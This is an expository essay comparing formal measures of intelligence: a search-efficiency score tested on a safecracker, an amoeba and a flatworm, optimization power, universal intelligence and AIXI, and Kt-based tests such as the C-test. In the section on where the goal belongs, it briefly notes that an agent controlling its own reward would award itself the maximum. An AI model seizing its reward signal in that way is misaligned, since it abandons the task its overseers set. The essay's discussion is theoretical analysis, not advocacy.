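The burglar's score also depends on how we describe the task. If the blind searcher keeps a list and never repeats a combination, its average drops to about 500,000 tries and her score drops to 3.52, a small change. Now suppose we describe the safe as three small locks in a row, each of which clicks when it is open. A blind searcher can then keep each number once it has clicked, so it needs 100 tries per number, or 300 in all. The burglar's score falls to 0.30, although she does exactly what she did before, because noticing the clicks was the clever part of her search and the new description gives them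 to the blind searcher.

According to *How genius works*, a Straight Dope message board post that retells a passage from the book *Genius*, many safes in the 1940s would open if each number was within two marks of the right one. If our burglar knows this, she needs to try only every fifth mark and can finish in 31.5 tries. But the tolerance also means that 125 of the million settings open the safe, so the blind searcher needs only 8,000 tries. The burglar is nearly five times faster than before, but her score has fallen to 2.40. An analyst who didn't know about the tolerance would assume that only one setting worked and would give her 4.50.

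| Description of the safe | Blind tries | Burglar's tries | K |
|---|---|---|---|
| One working setting, repeats allowed | 1,000,000 | 151.5 | 3.82 |
| One working setting, no repeats | 500,000 | 151.5 | 3.52 |
| Three locks in a row | 300 | 151.5 | 0.30 |
| Tolerance of two marks | 8,000 | 31.5 | 2.40 |
| Same tolerance, unknown to the analyst | 1,000,000 | 31.5 | 4.50 |

Chis-Ciure and Levin also say that K adds up over independent stages of a search if the overall ratio of costs is the product of the ratios for the stages. That condition is hard to meet, because the costs of successive stages add and do not multiply. For example, the burglar's K is 0.30 for each of the three locks in a row, and it is also 0.30 for the whole row.

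### An amoeba and a flatworm

The amoeba *Dictyostelium* crawls up a gradient of the chemical cyclic AMP. In Chis-Ciure and Levin's description, its states are about 500 patches of the cell's surface, and its operators are protrusions about 3 micrometres long, which it makes roughly every 15 seconds. Membrane tension sets the constraints, the energy spent on movement supplies the evaluation, and the horizon is a single step of about 0.3 seconds, the time the chemical takes to diffuse across the cell.

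To get a score, they estimate how long the cell takes to travel 100 micrometres, about ten times its own length. For a cell that crawls at random, they divide the square of the distance by a measured motility of 30 to 40 square micrometres a minute, which gives 15,000 to 20,000 seconds. For a cell that follows the gradient, they estimate about 100 seconds. The ratio is 150 to 200, so K lies between 2.18 and 2.30. They note that another common formula for random movement would halve the random cell's time and lower K to between 1.88 and 2.00.

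Chis-Ciure and Levin take this as a sign that K is robust, but other parts of the estimate are shakier. A cell that advances 3 micrometres every 15 seconds takes 500 seconds to cover the distance, not 100, which lowers K to about 1.5 or 1.6. On the other hand, their formula gives roughly the time a randomly crawling cell needs to get 100 micrometres away in any direction. Finding food in one particular direction would take longer, by an amount that depends on the size of the dish. They also compute the score without using the 500 patches, the membrane tension or the horizon.

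Their flatworm case gives a far larger K. When researchers kept planarians in a solution of barium chloride, about 83% of the worms lost their heads within 72 hours. By day 37, the worms had fully regrown heads that tolerated barium. In the new heads, about 2,700 of the 138,026 known coding sequences had changed their activity. Chis-Ciure and Levin suppose that tolerance requires the right change in only ten of these 2,700 genes, which can be chosen in about 5.6 × 10²⁷ ways. If 100,000 stem cells each tried a new set of ten every 30 hours, covering every set would take 6 × 10²⁷ seconds, or about 190 billion billion years. The worms took 37 days, or 3.2 × 10⁶ seconds, so K is about 21.

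Chis-Ciure and Levin call this K of 21 a minimum, but it isn't really a lower bound, because they don't estimate how many sets of ten genes would work. They assume the blind search has to try every set, which makes sense if only one works. If one set in a million works, K falls to 15, and if one in a million billion works, it falls to 6. Their estimate is cautious in one respect, because they limit the blind search to the 2,700 genes that matter. If it had to pick ten from all 138,026, K would rise to about 38. A high K also wouldn't prove that the worms searched at all, since they might have inherited a general stress response that happens to protect them against barium.

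The claim that the worms do better than random search is still believable. Worms that tried random combinations of genes would die long before they found a good one, so something must narrow the possibilities. The evidence supports this conclusion, but not any particular value of K.

### Optimization power

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, had proposed a related measure in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). His measure starts from the result of a process. Rank all possible outcomes by how much the process "prefers" them, count those that are at least as good as the one it achieved, and work out what share of all outcomes they make up. The smaller the share, the greater the optimization power:

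optimization power = log₂(all outcomes / outcomes at least as good).

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) illustrates the definition with a process that achieves the second-best of eight outcomes. Two of the eight are at least as good as the one achieved, so the process has exerted log₂(8/2) = 2 bits of optimization power. The greedy procedure's delivery route ranks second of six for distance, which gives log₂(6/2) ≈ 1.58 bits under that goal, and last for waiting times, which gives log₂(6/6) = 0 bits.

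Opening the million-combination safe scores 19.9 bits, even when the blind searcher eventually does it. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post objected that the measure leaves out the number of trials and mostly tracks the size of the problem space. Another, under his follow-up post *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008), compared two ways of filling ten million binary digits. If all the digits have to be the same, only two strings qualify, so success scores 9,999,999 bits. If the digits have to form a sound file of a pleasant song, vastly more strings qualify, so success scores less. Yet composing a song is much harder than producing identical digits, which takes only a few lines of code.

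Yudkowsky replied that the first job looks easy only because a human sees the short program immediately. Someone who could only submit random strings and be told "yes" or "no" would find it harder than the second. He is right about that searcher, but his reply shows that optimization power measures difficulty only for a blind searcher, so someone with almost no intelligence can succeed at a task with a high figure.

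Yudkowsky defined intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization" rather than optimization power alone, and he suggested dividing the bits of optimization power by the resources used. The economist Robin Hanson objected that this division made little sense, and Yudkowsky conceded that it was handwaving. In his example of the problem, one mind achieves 40 bits with a trillion computing operations and another achieves 80 bits with two trillion. Both get 40 bits per trillion operations, but they may not be equally well designed.

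Subtraction works better than division here. A blind searcher that draws outcomes at random needs, on average, as many tries as the total number of outcomes divided by the number that are good enough. The optimization power is therefore just the logarithm of the blind cost, and Chis-Ciure and Levin's score follows from it:

K × log₂10 = optimization power − log₂(tries the agent used).

The burglar used 151.5 tries, or 7.2 bits, and subtracting that from 19.9 leaves 12.7 bits, or a K of 3.82. The same formula can be applied to Yudkowsky's two minds if each try counts as one operation. Blind search would need about 1.1 trillion tries to achieve 40 bits, so the mind that used a trillion operations barely beats chance. Blind search would need about 1.2 trillion trillion tries to achieve 80 bits, so the other mind is about 600 billion times as efficient as chance, with a K of about 11.8.

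This answers one of Hanson's complaints but leaves a harder one. Solvers use time, memory and energy, and K requires combining these into a single measure. A faster solver that uses more memory could rank above or below its rival, depending on the weight given to memory. Yudkowsky considered using market prices as weights but rejected them because a society that values its resources badly would produce bad prices. He was willing to accept a partial ordering, in which one mind counts as more intelligent than another if it does better with the same resources, and some pairs of minds can't be ranked.

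### Single steps, whole plans and a puzzle cube

K covers the whole search, so it doesn't show what made the search efficient. Michael Hochberg's *A Theory of Intelligences* (2024) splits intelligence into *solving*, or reducing uncertainty at the current step, and *planning*, or choosing a good sequence of steps. In chess, solving is choosing a single move, while planning is working out a line of attack that depends on several later moves.

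Hochberg scores solving by how much of the useful information available at each subgoal the system actually gains. If the system visits N subgoals, gains Uₙ of the Ûₙ available at subgoal n, and that information has relevance Rₙ to the final goal, the solving score is

U = (1/N) Σ RₙUₙ/Ûₙ.

The planning score A is the average information available per step on the path the system chose, divided by the same average on the best possible path. He combines the two as

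I = U(α + βA), with α + β = 1.

A system that can't solve anything scores 0 however well it plans, because planning only adds to what solving achieves. The weight β sets how much planning counts. Suppose a tactician scores 0.8 for solving and 0.5 for planning, while a strategist scores 0.6 and 1. The tactician wins by 0.72 to 0.60 if β is 0.2, but the strategist wins by 0.60 to 0.48 if β is 0.8. Hochberg acknowledges that such weights are arbitrary, and he asks whether a smart algorithm with a wrong answer should rank above a dumb algorithm with a right one. A multiple-choice exam rewards the dumb algorithm, but an examiner who cares about method would prefer the smart one.

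The division into solving and planning helps with diagnosis, since a van that handles each junction well but visits the districts in a poor order needs a different fix from one that keeps missing its turns. It is a less complete measure of saved search, because Hochberg's solving score leaves out the time spent at each subgoal, although he suggests dividing by it as a first approximation.

Kardeş, Krakauer and Grochow (2025), in *Physical Complexity of a Cognitive Artifact*, measured search on a real puzzle and compared strategies one by one. The Soma cube has seven pieces that fit together into a 3 × 3 × 3 cube, with 240 essentially different solutions. From samples of partly built cubes, they estimated that a solver has about 29 possible moves on average, with fewer as the cube fills up. They then ran several search programs and calculated an *effective branching factor* b* for each from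 the number of positions N that it generated:

1 + b* + (b*)² + … + (b*)⁶ = N.

A search with a b* of 10 generates 1,111,111 positions, and one with a b* of 5 generates 19,531. Halving b* therefore reduces the number of positions generated by a factor of 57, which corresponds to 1.76 points of K.

The simplest program puts pieces in random empty places and backtracks when it gets stuck. The others add strategies that imitate what people do with the physical puzzle, such as building outwards from a corner or filling the bottom layer first. One abandons any position with an enclosed gap of one or two cells, because every piece has at least three cubes. Another fills the empty cell with the fewest possible placements next. The most effective program also stores "landmarks", which are partial cubes that lead to many solutions, and dead ends, which lead to none. The largest improvements came from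 abandoning hopeless positions and from landmarks.

The program has to find the landmarks before it starts on the puzzle. Kardeş and colleagues report that storing more landmarks lengthens this preparation and shortens the search. Counting only the search will therefore overrate the program that prepared the longest. As with the trained route-finder, whether to count preparation depends on how many times the solver will use it.

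The study also shows how much the representation of a problem can affect the search. The same puzzle can be written as a logical formula with more than 150,000 clauses, which no person could solve by reasoning through it. Wooden pieces can't overlap, so a person at a table never has to consider the thousands of assignments in which they do. Kardeş and colleagues call this the "Principle of Materiality", meaning that the physical form of a problem can change the space a solver has to search. Part of the reduction in search comes from the wooden pieces, so a score that credits the person with all of it is too high.

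### Who chooses the space and the baseline

Chis-Ciure and Levin acknowledge that K depends on how researchers choose to describe a system. For a random walk through a small circuit of brain cells, they list the strengths of the connections, the firing rates and complete sequences of electrical pulses as possible states. Each choice gives a different number of states and so a different score. They argue that K is valuable because using it requires researchers to state such choices openly. Stating assumptions does help, as the flatworm calculation shows, but it doesn't make them correct. The AI researchers Douglas Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum made the same dependence explicit in a definition quoted in Yudkowsky's follow-up post. They called intelligence the power to find an adequate solution quickly in what appears "to observers" to be an immense search space.

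The choice of space can also hide the most intelligent step. Newell and Simon describe a chessboard with two diagonally opposite corners cut off, which leaves 62 squares, and ask whether 31 dominoes can cover it. A solver could try every arrangement, but a better one notices that the missing corners have the same colour while every domino covers one square of each colour, so no covering exists. In the space of domino arrangements, a random walk never reaches a covering, so its expected number of steps is infinite and K is undefined. In a space that describes boards by their colour counts, a subtraction gives the answer, so there is almost no search to save. Neither calculation counts the step of thinking to look at the colours. Newell and Simon suggested that the search has moved into a space of possible representations, and said that nobody yet understood how to search it.

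The random walk is one possible zero point, but it gives a positive K to a stone rolling down a hill, because the stone reaches the bottom much sooner than a random walk over the hillside would. Adding gravity to the constraints prevents this, but then the analyst has to know in advance which regularities are mere physics and which show intelligence. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* instead starts from a default, meaning what would probably happen if the agent didn't act. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) similarly proposes a reference agent, which may be one that does nothing. The stone then scores zero, which seems right. But an agent that does nothing never opens the safe, so every successful burglar is infinitely better than this baseline, and ratios to it can't rank them.

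None of this matters for two searchers in the same space. If their scores are K₁ and K₂, the blind cost cancels and

K₁ − K₂ = log₁₀(τ₂ / τ₁).

A burglar who needs 150 tries scores exactly one point higher than one who needs 1,500, however many tries a random walk would take. Such comparisons are sound, but they show only that the first burglar needs fewer tries, which is clear without the random walk as a baseline.

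Chis-Ciure and Levin also hope to use K to place amoebas, flatworms and vertebrate brains on one axis. They say that K corrects for the difficulty of the task because both costs grow with the size of the space, but the correction is only partial. Opening the safe takes at least one try, so even a thief who has been told the combination can't score above 6. A flatworm with a K of 21 didn't necessarily search better than that thief, because a mediocre searcher in an enormous space has so much more effort to save that it can easily outscore a perfect searcher in a small one, even by fifteen orders of magnitude.

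Dividing each score by the highest score the space allows would instead give the burglar 3.82 out of 6, or 0.64. But somebody who always picks the right one of two doors would get a perfect 1, so this method exaggerates success on trivial problems just as K exaggerates success in huge spaces. To rank opening the safe above picking the right door, or a flatworm growing a new head above both, one has to decide how much weight to give each problem.

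## Success across all computable environments

Legg and Hutter's measure, universal intelligence, includes every environment that a computer could simulate. A single rule sets how much each environment counts, so they don't have to weigh problems one at a time. An amoeba, a safecracker and a chess program would all face the same infinite list of environments with the same weights. The measure makes exact each part of their informal definition of intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments.

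### Goals as rewards

The goal is the hardest part to formalise, because the agent has to know what it is supposed to achieve. A designer could build the goal in, but the agent would then have only one. A tester could explain the goal in words, but a dog wouldn't understand, let alone a simple program. Legg and Hutter therefore use rewards, as animal trainers do. A dog may only want treats, but the trainer can make the treats depend on sitting, fetching or finding a hidden ball. Similarly, the agent's goal is always to collect as much reward as possible, and a tester changes the task by changing what earns the reward.

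The method has a drawback that animal researchers know well. A dog that doesn't fetch may be unable to, or it may not have worked out that fetching earns treats. Universal intelligence doesn't distinguish between these failures, so an agent's score depends on working out what the task is as well as being able to do it.

Formally, the agent and the environment take turns. The environment sends a perception, which consists of an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent replies with an action from a finite list. A heating system might receive "cold" with a reward of 0, "warm" with a reward of 1 or "hot" with a reward of 0.3. The exchange builds up a history,

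o₁ r₁ a₁ o₂ r₂ a₂ o₃ r₃ a₃ …,

where o, r and a stand for observations, rewards and actions. The agent, written π, is a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action after any history. The environment, written μ, is a rule that gives the probability of each possible next perception.

### Adding up the reward

"As much reward as possible" is still ambiguous. Suppose a steady agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 in every cycle. An exploring agent averages 0.2 a cycle for its first 80 cycles while it tries things out, then earns 1 in every cycle. After 100 cycles, the steady agent leads by 90 to 36. After 640 cycles they are level, and from then on the exploring agent is ahead.

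Reinforcement learning usually handles this by discounting, which multiplies a reward i cycles away by γⁱ, where γ is below 1. If γ is 0.95, a reward 100 cycles away keeps less than 1% of its value, and the agent has little reason to plan more than about 20 cycles ahead. Legg and Hutter object that for any γ, some task will require planning further ahead. Looking five moves ahead is enough for noughts and crosses but not for chess. They also want a single measure of intelligence rather than one for each value of γ.

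Their solution is to admit only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1. An agent's success in an environment is then simply

V(π, μ) = the expected value of r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …,

which lies between 0 and 1. Each environment now has its own timetable. One may pay out almost everything in the first ten cycles, and another may pay nothing until the millionth. The measure includes both, so nobody has to decide how patient an intelligent agent should be, although the weights of the environments decide it indirectly.

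### Which environments count, and how much

A wide range of environments is essential to the definition. Legg and Hutter point out that Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player if someone changed the rules of chess, while Deep Blue, the IBM computer that played him, would be useless until its engineers had reworked it. To make the range as wide as they can, they include all computable environments, meaning those whose probabilities a program can calculate. These environments can involve chance. For example, a very short program can assign equal probabilities to heads and tails, even though no program can predict the tosses of a fair coin.

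Legg and Hutter defend treating the real world as computable by arguing that no known law of physics is uncomputable, and that if one were found, a computable approximation would still be extremely accurate in most situations. That seems a good enough defence for a measure of this kind.

Computable environments can't all have the same positive weight, because there are infinitely many of them and the weights would add up to infinity. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simple environments. They reason that an agent never knows for certain what kind of environment it is in, and many explanations will fit what it has seen so far. A sensible agent follows Occam's razor and prefers the simple ones, so a measure of intelligence should, on average, give such agents higher scores.

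The words "on average" are important, as one of their examples shows. A man lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or no?" You get the note if you say yes, and he keeps it if you say no. After twelve rounds you would surely say yes again. But he shoots anyone who says yes in the thirteenth round, so a player too dim to notice the pattern may survive by saying no. Saying yes was still the intelligent choice. If environments in which the obvious pattern continues have more weight than those in which the man shoots in round thirteen, the intelligent player gets the higher score overall.

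The weight of an environment is 2^(−K(μ)), where K(μ) is its Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of its shortest program. Every extra bit therefore halves the weight. The weight equals the chance of producing that program by tossing a coin for each bit, which is 1 in 1,024 for a 10-bit program and 1 in 2,048 for an 11-bit one. On the kind of reference machine Legg and Hutter use, no valid program is the beginning of another, which guarantees that the weights add up to no more than 1.

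The universal intelligence of an agent is its success in each environment, multiplied by that environment's weight and added up:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ),

where the sum covers every computable environment μ whose total reward can't exceed 1. The score therefore also lies between 0 and 1.

An environment's weight depends on the length of its description, not on how hard it is to do well there. Simple environments can be hard, and an environment with enormously complicated rules would have very little weight even if it gave the full reward whatever the agent did.

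### Simple agents and a small calculation

Legg and Hutter can't calculate any agent's score, but they argue that the formula ranks simple agents sensibly. An agent that acts at random scores low because it can't exploit even the simplest regularity. A basic learner, which keeps a table of how much reward has followed each action after each observation, should do better in almost every environment.

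The basic learner fails at a game in which the agent presses one of two buttons and earns a reward whenever it presses a different button from last time. The learner's table doesn't include the previous action, so neither button ever looks better than the other. A learner that remembers two steps back solves the game.

Success on the playground slide depends on looking ahead, and remembering more doesn't help. An agent at the bottom can rest for a small reward, or climb for no reward and then slide down in the next cycle for sixteen times the resting reward. Rewards shrink over time, but an agent that keeps climbing still earns about five times as much in total as one that always rests. A learner that considers only its next reward will rest, while one that looks two rewards ahead will climb.

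Each of these learners can exploit everything the previous one could, and more, so Legg and Hutter expect each to score higher than the last. They admit that such comparisons become difficult with more complicated agents. They also say it is hard to know without experiments how well a human would do, since much of the human brain specialises in processing information from the senses.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose the only environments were the switching game, the slide and chess, with complexities of 3, 5 and 10 bits and rewards scaled so that perfect play earns 1. The specialist is a perfect chess program that always gives the same reply in the other two games. The generalist is a simple learner that does fairly well at the two small games but loses nearly all its chess games.

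| Environment | Complexity | Weight | Specialist's reward | Generalist's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switching game | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Slide | 5 bits | 1/32 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Chess | 10 bits | 1/1,024 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Weighted total | | | 0.0072 | 0.0876 |

The specialist's total is 0/8 + 0.2/32 + 1/1,024, and the generalist's is 0.6/8 + 0.4/32 + 0.1/1,024, which is about twelve times as high. This result depends on the weights, since the specialist would win by 1.2 to 1.1 if all three environments counted equally. Learning to play perfect chess would raise the generalist's total by only 0.0009, about as much as improving from 0.6 to 0.607 at the switching game.

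Nobody can fill in such a table with real Kolmogorov complexities, because they aren't computable and depend on the reference machine. Legg and Hutter's claim that Deep Blue would score very low therefore rests on argument rather than calculation.

The low score for Deep Blue is what one would want from a measure of general ability. But real chess takes far more than 10 bits to describe, and so do medicine, engineering and nearly everything else people value, so they all have tiny weights. Legg and Hutter say that an agent with a very high score must do well in most simple environments and reasonably well in many complex ones. They are right about simple environments, but their claim about complex ones is weaker, because the combined weight of all environments above a given complexity shrinks towards zero as that complexity rises. An agent could therefore score extremely close to the maximum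 and still be hopeless at everything beyond some level of complexity. In practice, an agent that learns every simple regularity quickly will probably learn some complex ones too, but the formula doesn't guarantee it.

### AIXI, the agent with the highest score

*A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* rewrites universal intelligence as the agent's expected reward in an environment chosen at random. Each environment's chance of being chosen equals its weight, and the agent isn't told which one was chosen. If the weights add up to less than 1, the remaining probability goes to an outcome with no reward.

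The best possible player of the lottery is an agent called AIXI, which Hutter had devised some years earlier. Universal intelligence in fact grew out of AIXI. Legg (2008), in *Machine Super Intelligence*, describes taking a theory for defining powerful agents and turning it on its head to define intelligence. In each cycle, AIXI does the following:

1. It considers every environment it might be in and works out how probable each one made the history so far. Environments that contradict the history drop out.
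2. It multiplies these probabilities by the environments' original weights, which gives its current odds.
3. For each action, it works out every possible future and how likely that future is, assuming that it will continue to choose its actions in the best way.
4. It takes the action with the highest expected total reward.

In the game with the $10 notes, both "yes always wins the note" and "yes wins the note except in round thirteen, when the man shoots" fit the first twelve rounds. If describing the exception takes 10 extra bits, AIXI considers the simple rule 1,024 times as likely, so it says yes in round thirteen and, in this case, gets shot. If AIXI faced only the three environments in the table, it would start with odds of 128 to 32 to 1 on the switching game, the slide and chess. It would soon find out which one it was in and then play as well as anyone could.

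*Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (2011) expresses the whole idea as a single choice of policy. For every policy, multiply its total reward in each environment by that environment's probability, add up the results, and pick the policy with the largest sum. With Legg and Hutter's weights as the probabilities, the sum is universal intelligence, so AIXI has the highest score by construction. (There is a technical wrinkle. *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) follows the usual practice of also admitting environments that are only "semicomputable", which means roughly that a program can approach their probabilities from below but never knows how close it is. The exact maximiser of Legg and Hutter's score is the version of AIXI that considers only the environments in their sum.)

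AIXI gets a top score by construction, but Legg describes a more substantial result of Hutter's. If any single agent could learn to behave optimally in every environment of a particular class, then an AIXI-style agent built for that class will do so. The class can include card games, classification tasks and many other standard problems. The condition excludes environments with irreversible mistakes. In one of Legg's examples, the agent's first action sends it to heaven or hell for ever, so an agent that chooses wrongly can't recover by learning. Legg also warns that the result applies only in the long run and doesn't guarantee how quickly the agent learns.

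Nobody can build AIXI, because its calculation needs the same uncomputable weights. Even with those weights, planning would take far too much computation. With ten possible actions and ten possible perceptions per cycle, looking twenty cycles ahead means considering 10⁴⁰ futures. Hutter calls AIXI "more a theory or formal definition rather than an algorithm" in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012). Researchers have written programs that imitate it on a small scale. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration, runs such agents in small grid worlds because learning and planning this way take so much computation. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) still describes practical approximations as the main interest here.

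Universal intelligence is uncomputable too. Besides the weights, it involves a sum over infinitely many environments, and the expected reward in each one may depend on infinitely many cycles.

### Where the goal and the body belong

Universal intelligence assigns a score to a policy. In the formal model of an agent given earlier, the policy is the combined effect of the goal, the interface, the memory and the solver. However, Legg and Hutter place the goal and most of the interface in the environment rather than the agent, so a strange goal or a broken camera does not lower the score the way a poor solver would.

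Legg and Hutter put the goal in the environment by having the environment issue the reward. They admit that this is a convenience. Strictly speaking, the universe contains no rewards, and a reward is an interpretation of the world's state. A more accurate framework would have a separate goal system that observed the world and rewarded the agent accordingly. Giving the agent full control of its own reward wouldn't work, because a perfect agent would award itself the maximum in every cycle. Legg and Hutter compare this to a person taking drugs.

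An agent's actions are only signals, so its body counts as part of the environment. In the case of the courier's van, the agent is the software that receives images and sends steering commands, while the tyres, motor and cameras belong to the environment. As under McCarthy's definition, a flat tyre does not change the software's intelligence, because its score is a sum over all environments, including some with good vans and some with bad ones.

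Only the memory and the solver remain inside the agent. So although Legg and Hutter define intelligence in terms of agents, their measure is much closer than it looks to McCarthy's "computational part" of the ability to achieve goals. But a solver receives a scoring rule with its problem, whereas Legg and Hutter's agent has to discover from its rewards what counts as success. The agent's score also depends on its memory, not just its solver. And an agent that pursues something other than reward will tend to score badly, however good its solver is.

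Some researchers think one also has to look inside the system. Legg and Hutter quote R. R. Gudwin, who wants to examine the structures and algorithms an intelligent system uses. They reply that they don't care whether an agent looks intelligent on the inside. Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018), in *AGI Safety Literature Review*, give a practical reason for judging agents by their results. If two agents with conflicting goals share an environment, the one with much higher universal intelligence will typically get its way. This is a good reason to care about what agents can achieve, but it supports universal intelligence as the measure less strongly, because that score gives most of its weight to very simple environments and the agents would be competing in one complicated world.

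Everitt and colleagues also note that the neat boundary between agent and environment is unrealistic for a robot, which is part of the world it acts on. A robot that drives into a river will ruin the computer that runs its policy, and Legg and Hutter's framework has no equivalent of this. *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) goes to the opposite extreme, with a framework in which the environment performs all of the agent's computations.

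### Why thinking is free

In Legg and Hutter's framework, nothing happens in the environment while the agent thinks. The exhaustive route-finder could spend 77 years on twenty addresses, send its answer as a single action, and earn the same reward as a program that found the same route in a millisecond. Several older definitions made limited resources part of intelligence, so Legg and Hutter had to justify leaving them out.

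Legg and Hutter mainly argue that adding resource limits to the definition of intelligence is "either superfluous, or wrong". If limited resources are unavoidable, the definition doesn't need to mention them, presumably because every real agent's behaviour already reflects them. If the limits are avoidable, and someone discovers a vastly more powerful kind of computer, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines are intelligent. They also appeal to ordinary usage: if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, we wouldn't call it more intelligent than the human just because its brain was smaller. Similarly, they accept that Ned Block's machine with the gigantic table of stored answers would score highly if it really succeeded across a huge range of environments, however absurdly inefficient it was.

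The example of the rat persuasively shows that what a system can achieve is separate from how much computation it needs, and that "intelligence" often refers to achievement. Legg and Hutter call the intelligence achieved per unit of computation the efficiency of intelligence, and describe improving it as a key goal of AI research.

The main argument is less convincing. The point about a new kind of computer is a good objection to P. Wang's definition, which requires an intelligent agent to have insufficient resources, but not to a measure that scores performance at a stated computing budget, because the new machines could have a larger budget and a higher score. Even if the limits are unavoidable, they differ from one case to another. The same route-finder produces a better policy with ten seconds to compute than with one, so it has two universal intelligence scores, and the definition doesn't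 specify which budget to use.

Universal intelligence does take account of one resource, the number of cycles an agent needs to learn what earns reward. An agent that needs fewer will usually collect more reward, and Legg and Hutter call such an agent in a sense "data efficient". Suppose an environment contains the clicking safe with a million combinations and gives a reward when the safe opens, but the reward halves with every 1,000 tries. The burglar who listens for clicks can expect about 0.90, while a blind searcher can expect about 0.001. Each try is an action and so takes a cycle. But if a burglar had a complete description of the lock, she could test all million combinations on a computer between actions. She would then open the safe on her first try and earn almost the full reward, because the simulated tries would not reduce it.

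## Intelligence as the difficulty of the problems solved

Testing a million combinations takes a lot of computation, but the burglar's universal intelligence score is not reduced by this effort. A third kind of measure defines a problem's difficulty as the effort needed to find a solution, ranks problems by difficulty, and reports how far up the scale a system gets. High-jump judges similarly score an athlete by the highest bar she can clear, not by an average over all heights that gives the lowest bars the most weight.

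Universal intelligence gives the most weight to the simplest environments. In *Measuring universal intelligence*, the computer scientists José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe (2010) point out that environments with a complexity of four bits or less would have about 95% of the weight. A genius who was bad at simple things would therefore get a poor score. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe also doubt that an agent that solves every problem below 20 bits and none above is more intelligent than one that does reasonably well at every level.

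### Difficulty without a population

Human testers usually find out how hard a question is by giving it to many people. Hernández-Orallo (2013), in *Complexity distribution of agent policies*, describes a common model from item response theory, the branch of statistics that deals with test questions. The chance that a person of ability θ answers correctly is

p(θ) = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

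where b is the question's difficulty, c is the chance of guessing right, and a is how sharply the question separates weak candidates from strong ones. With four options, c is 0.25, and somebody whose ability equals the difficulty has a 62.5% chance. If a is 1, somebody two units abler has a 91% chance, and somebody two units less able has a 34% chance.

This method needs a population of test-takers, and machines don't form one. In *IQ tests are not for machines, yet*, Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2012) call the idea of an average machine ridiculous, because a programmer can make a machine behave in any computable way, including failing easy questions and answering hard ones. Ranking tasks by how long people take to do them would make humans the standard again. So they argue that testers must calculate difficulty from the problem itself.

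Machines that fail easy questions are also harder to place on the scale. Suppose a machine solves the problems at every level from 1 to 10 except level 3. Hernández-Orallo (2016), in *AI Evaluation*, distinguishes best-case, worst-case and average performance. This machine's best result is a success at level 10, its worst is a failure at level 3, and its average is 90%. The choice of measure matters less for people, because someone who can solve problems at level 10 can nearly always solve those at level 3.

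### Program length plus the logarithm of running time

Solving a series of numbers or letters means finding the rule behind it, and one can write the rule as a program. Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest such program, however long it takes to run. Leonid Levin's variant, *Kt*, counts both length and time:

Kt(x) = min { l(p) + log₂ t(p) : U(p) = x },

where l(p) is the length of program p in bits and t(p) is the number of steps that the reference machine U takes to print x with it. Kt counts steps and not seconds, so buying a faster computer doesn't make a series easier.

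This sum tracks the effort of a solver that has no information about the series and simply tries programs. The solver can't run each program to the end before starting the next, because some never stop, so Levin's search method works in rounds. In round k, the solver runs every program of length l for 2^(k−l) steps, so each extra bit of length halves the number of steps a program gets. A program of length l that needs t steps therefore finishes in round l + log₂ t, rounded up. No valid program is the beginning of another, so round k takes at most 2ᵏ steps, and all the rounds up to and including it take less than twice that. The search therefore takes roughly 2^Kt steps, and Kt is roughly the logarithm of that number of steps.

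As an example with invented numbers, suppose three programs print the same series.

| Program | Length | Steps | Length + log₂ steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short but slow | 20 bits | 2³⁰ (about a billion) | 50 |
| Longer but quick | 30 bits | 2¹⁰ (1,024) | 40 |
| Copies out the series | 75 bits | 2⁵ (32) | 80 |

The Kolmogorov complexity of the series is 20 and its Kt is 40. A search finds the quick program after about 2⁴⁰ steps, or about 18 minutes at a billion steps a second. If the quick program didn't exist, the search would need about 2⁵⁰ steps, or 13 days. Kt would rise to 50, but the Kolmogorov complexity would still be 20 because it depends only on the short program.

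Kt is also computable. A program that copies out the series always exists, so the search always ends, and the round in which it ends gives Kt, rounded up to a whole bit. Kt still depends a little on the choice of reference machine. Legg and Hutter note that switching machines changes Kt by a limited amount only if each machine can simulate the other in linear time, slowing programs down by no more than a fixed factor.

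### The C-test

In 1998, Hernández-Orallo and N. Minaya-Collado used a variant of Kt to build an intelligence test. Each question of their *C-test* gives a series of letters and asks for the next one. A computer generated the series, and each has a complexity k, which is basically the number of instructions in the shortest program that produces it. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe give three examples:

- At k = 9, the series a, d, g, j continues with m.
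- At k = 12, the series a, a, z, c, y, e, x continues with g. Every other letter belongs to a sequence that runs backwards (a, z, y, x), and the letters between them move forwards two places at a time (a, c, e, g).
- At k = 14, the series c, a, b, d, b, c, c, e, c, d continues with d. One rule that fits is a group of letters that moves one place along the alphabet each time and repeats its last letter once more: *cab*, *dbcc*, *ecddd*.

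The questions run from k = 7 to k = 14 because those below 7 looked trivial to the designers and those above 14 were a real challenge for them.

The C-test leaves out series with two comparably simple continuations. For example, 1, 2, 4 continues with 8 if the rule is to double each number, and with 7 if the rule is to add 1, then 2, then 3. A series qualifies only if no other rule of similar complexity explains every symbol without exceptions, so 2, 4, 6, 8 would pass even though a more complex polynomial also fits it. This condition also makes the choice of reference machine less important, because changing the machine is less likely to change which of two rules is shorter when their lengths differ widely. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe say that the condition reduces both the ambiguity and the dependence on the reference machine without fully solving either problem.

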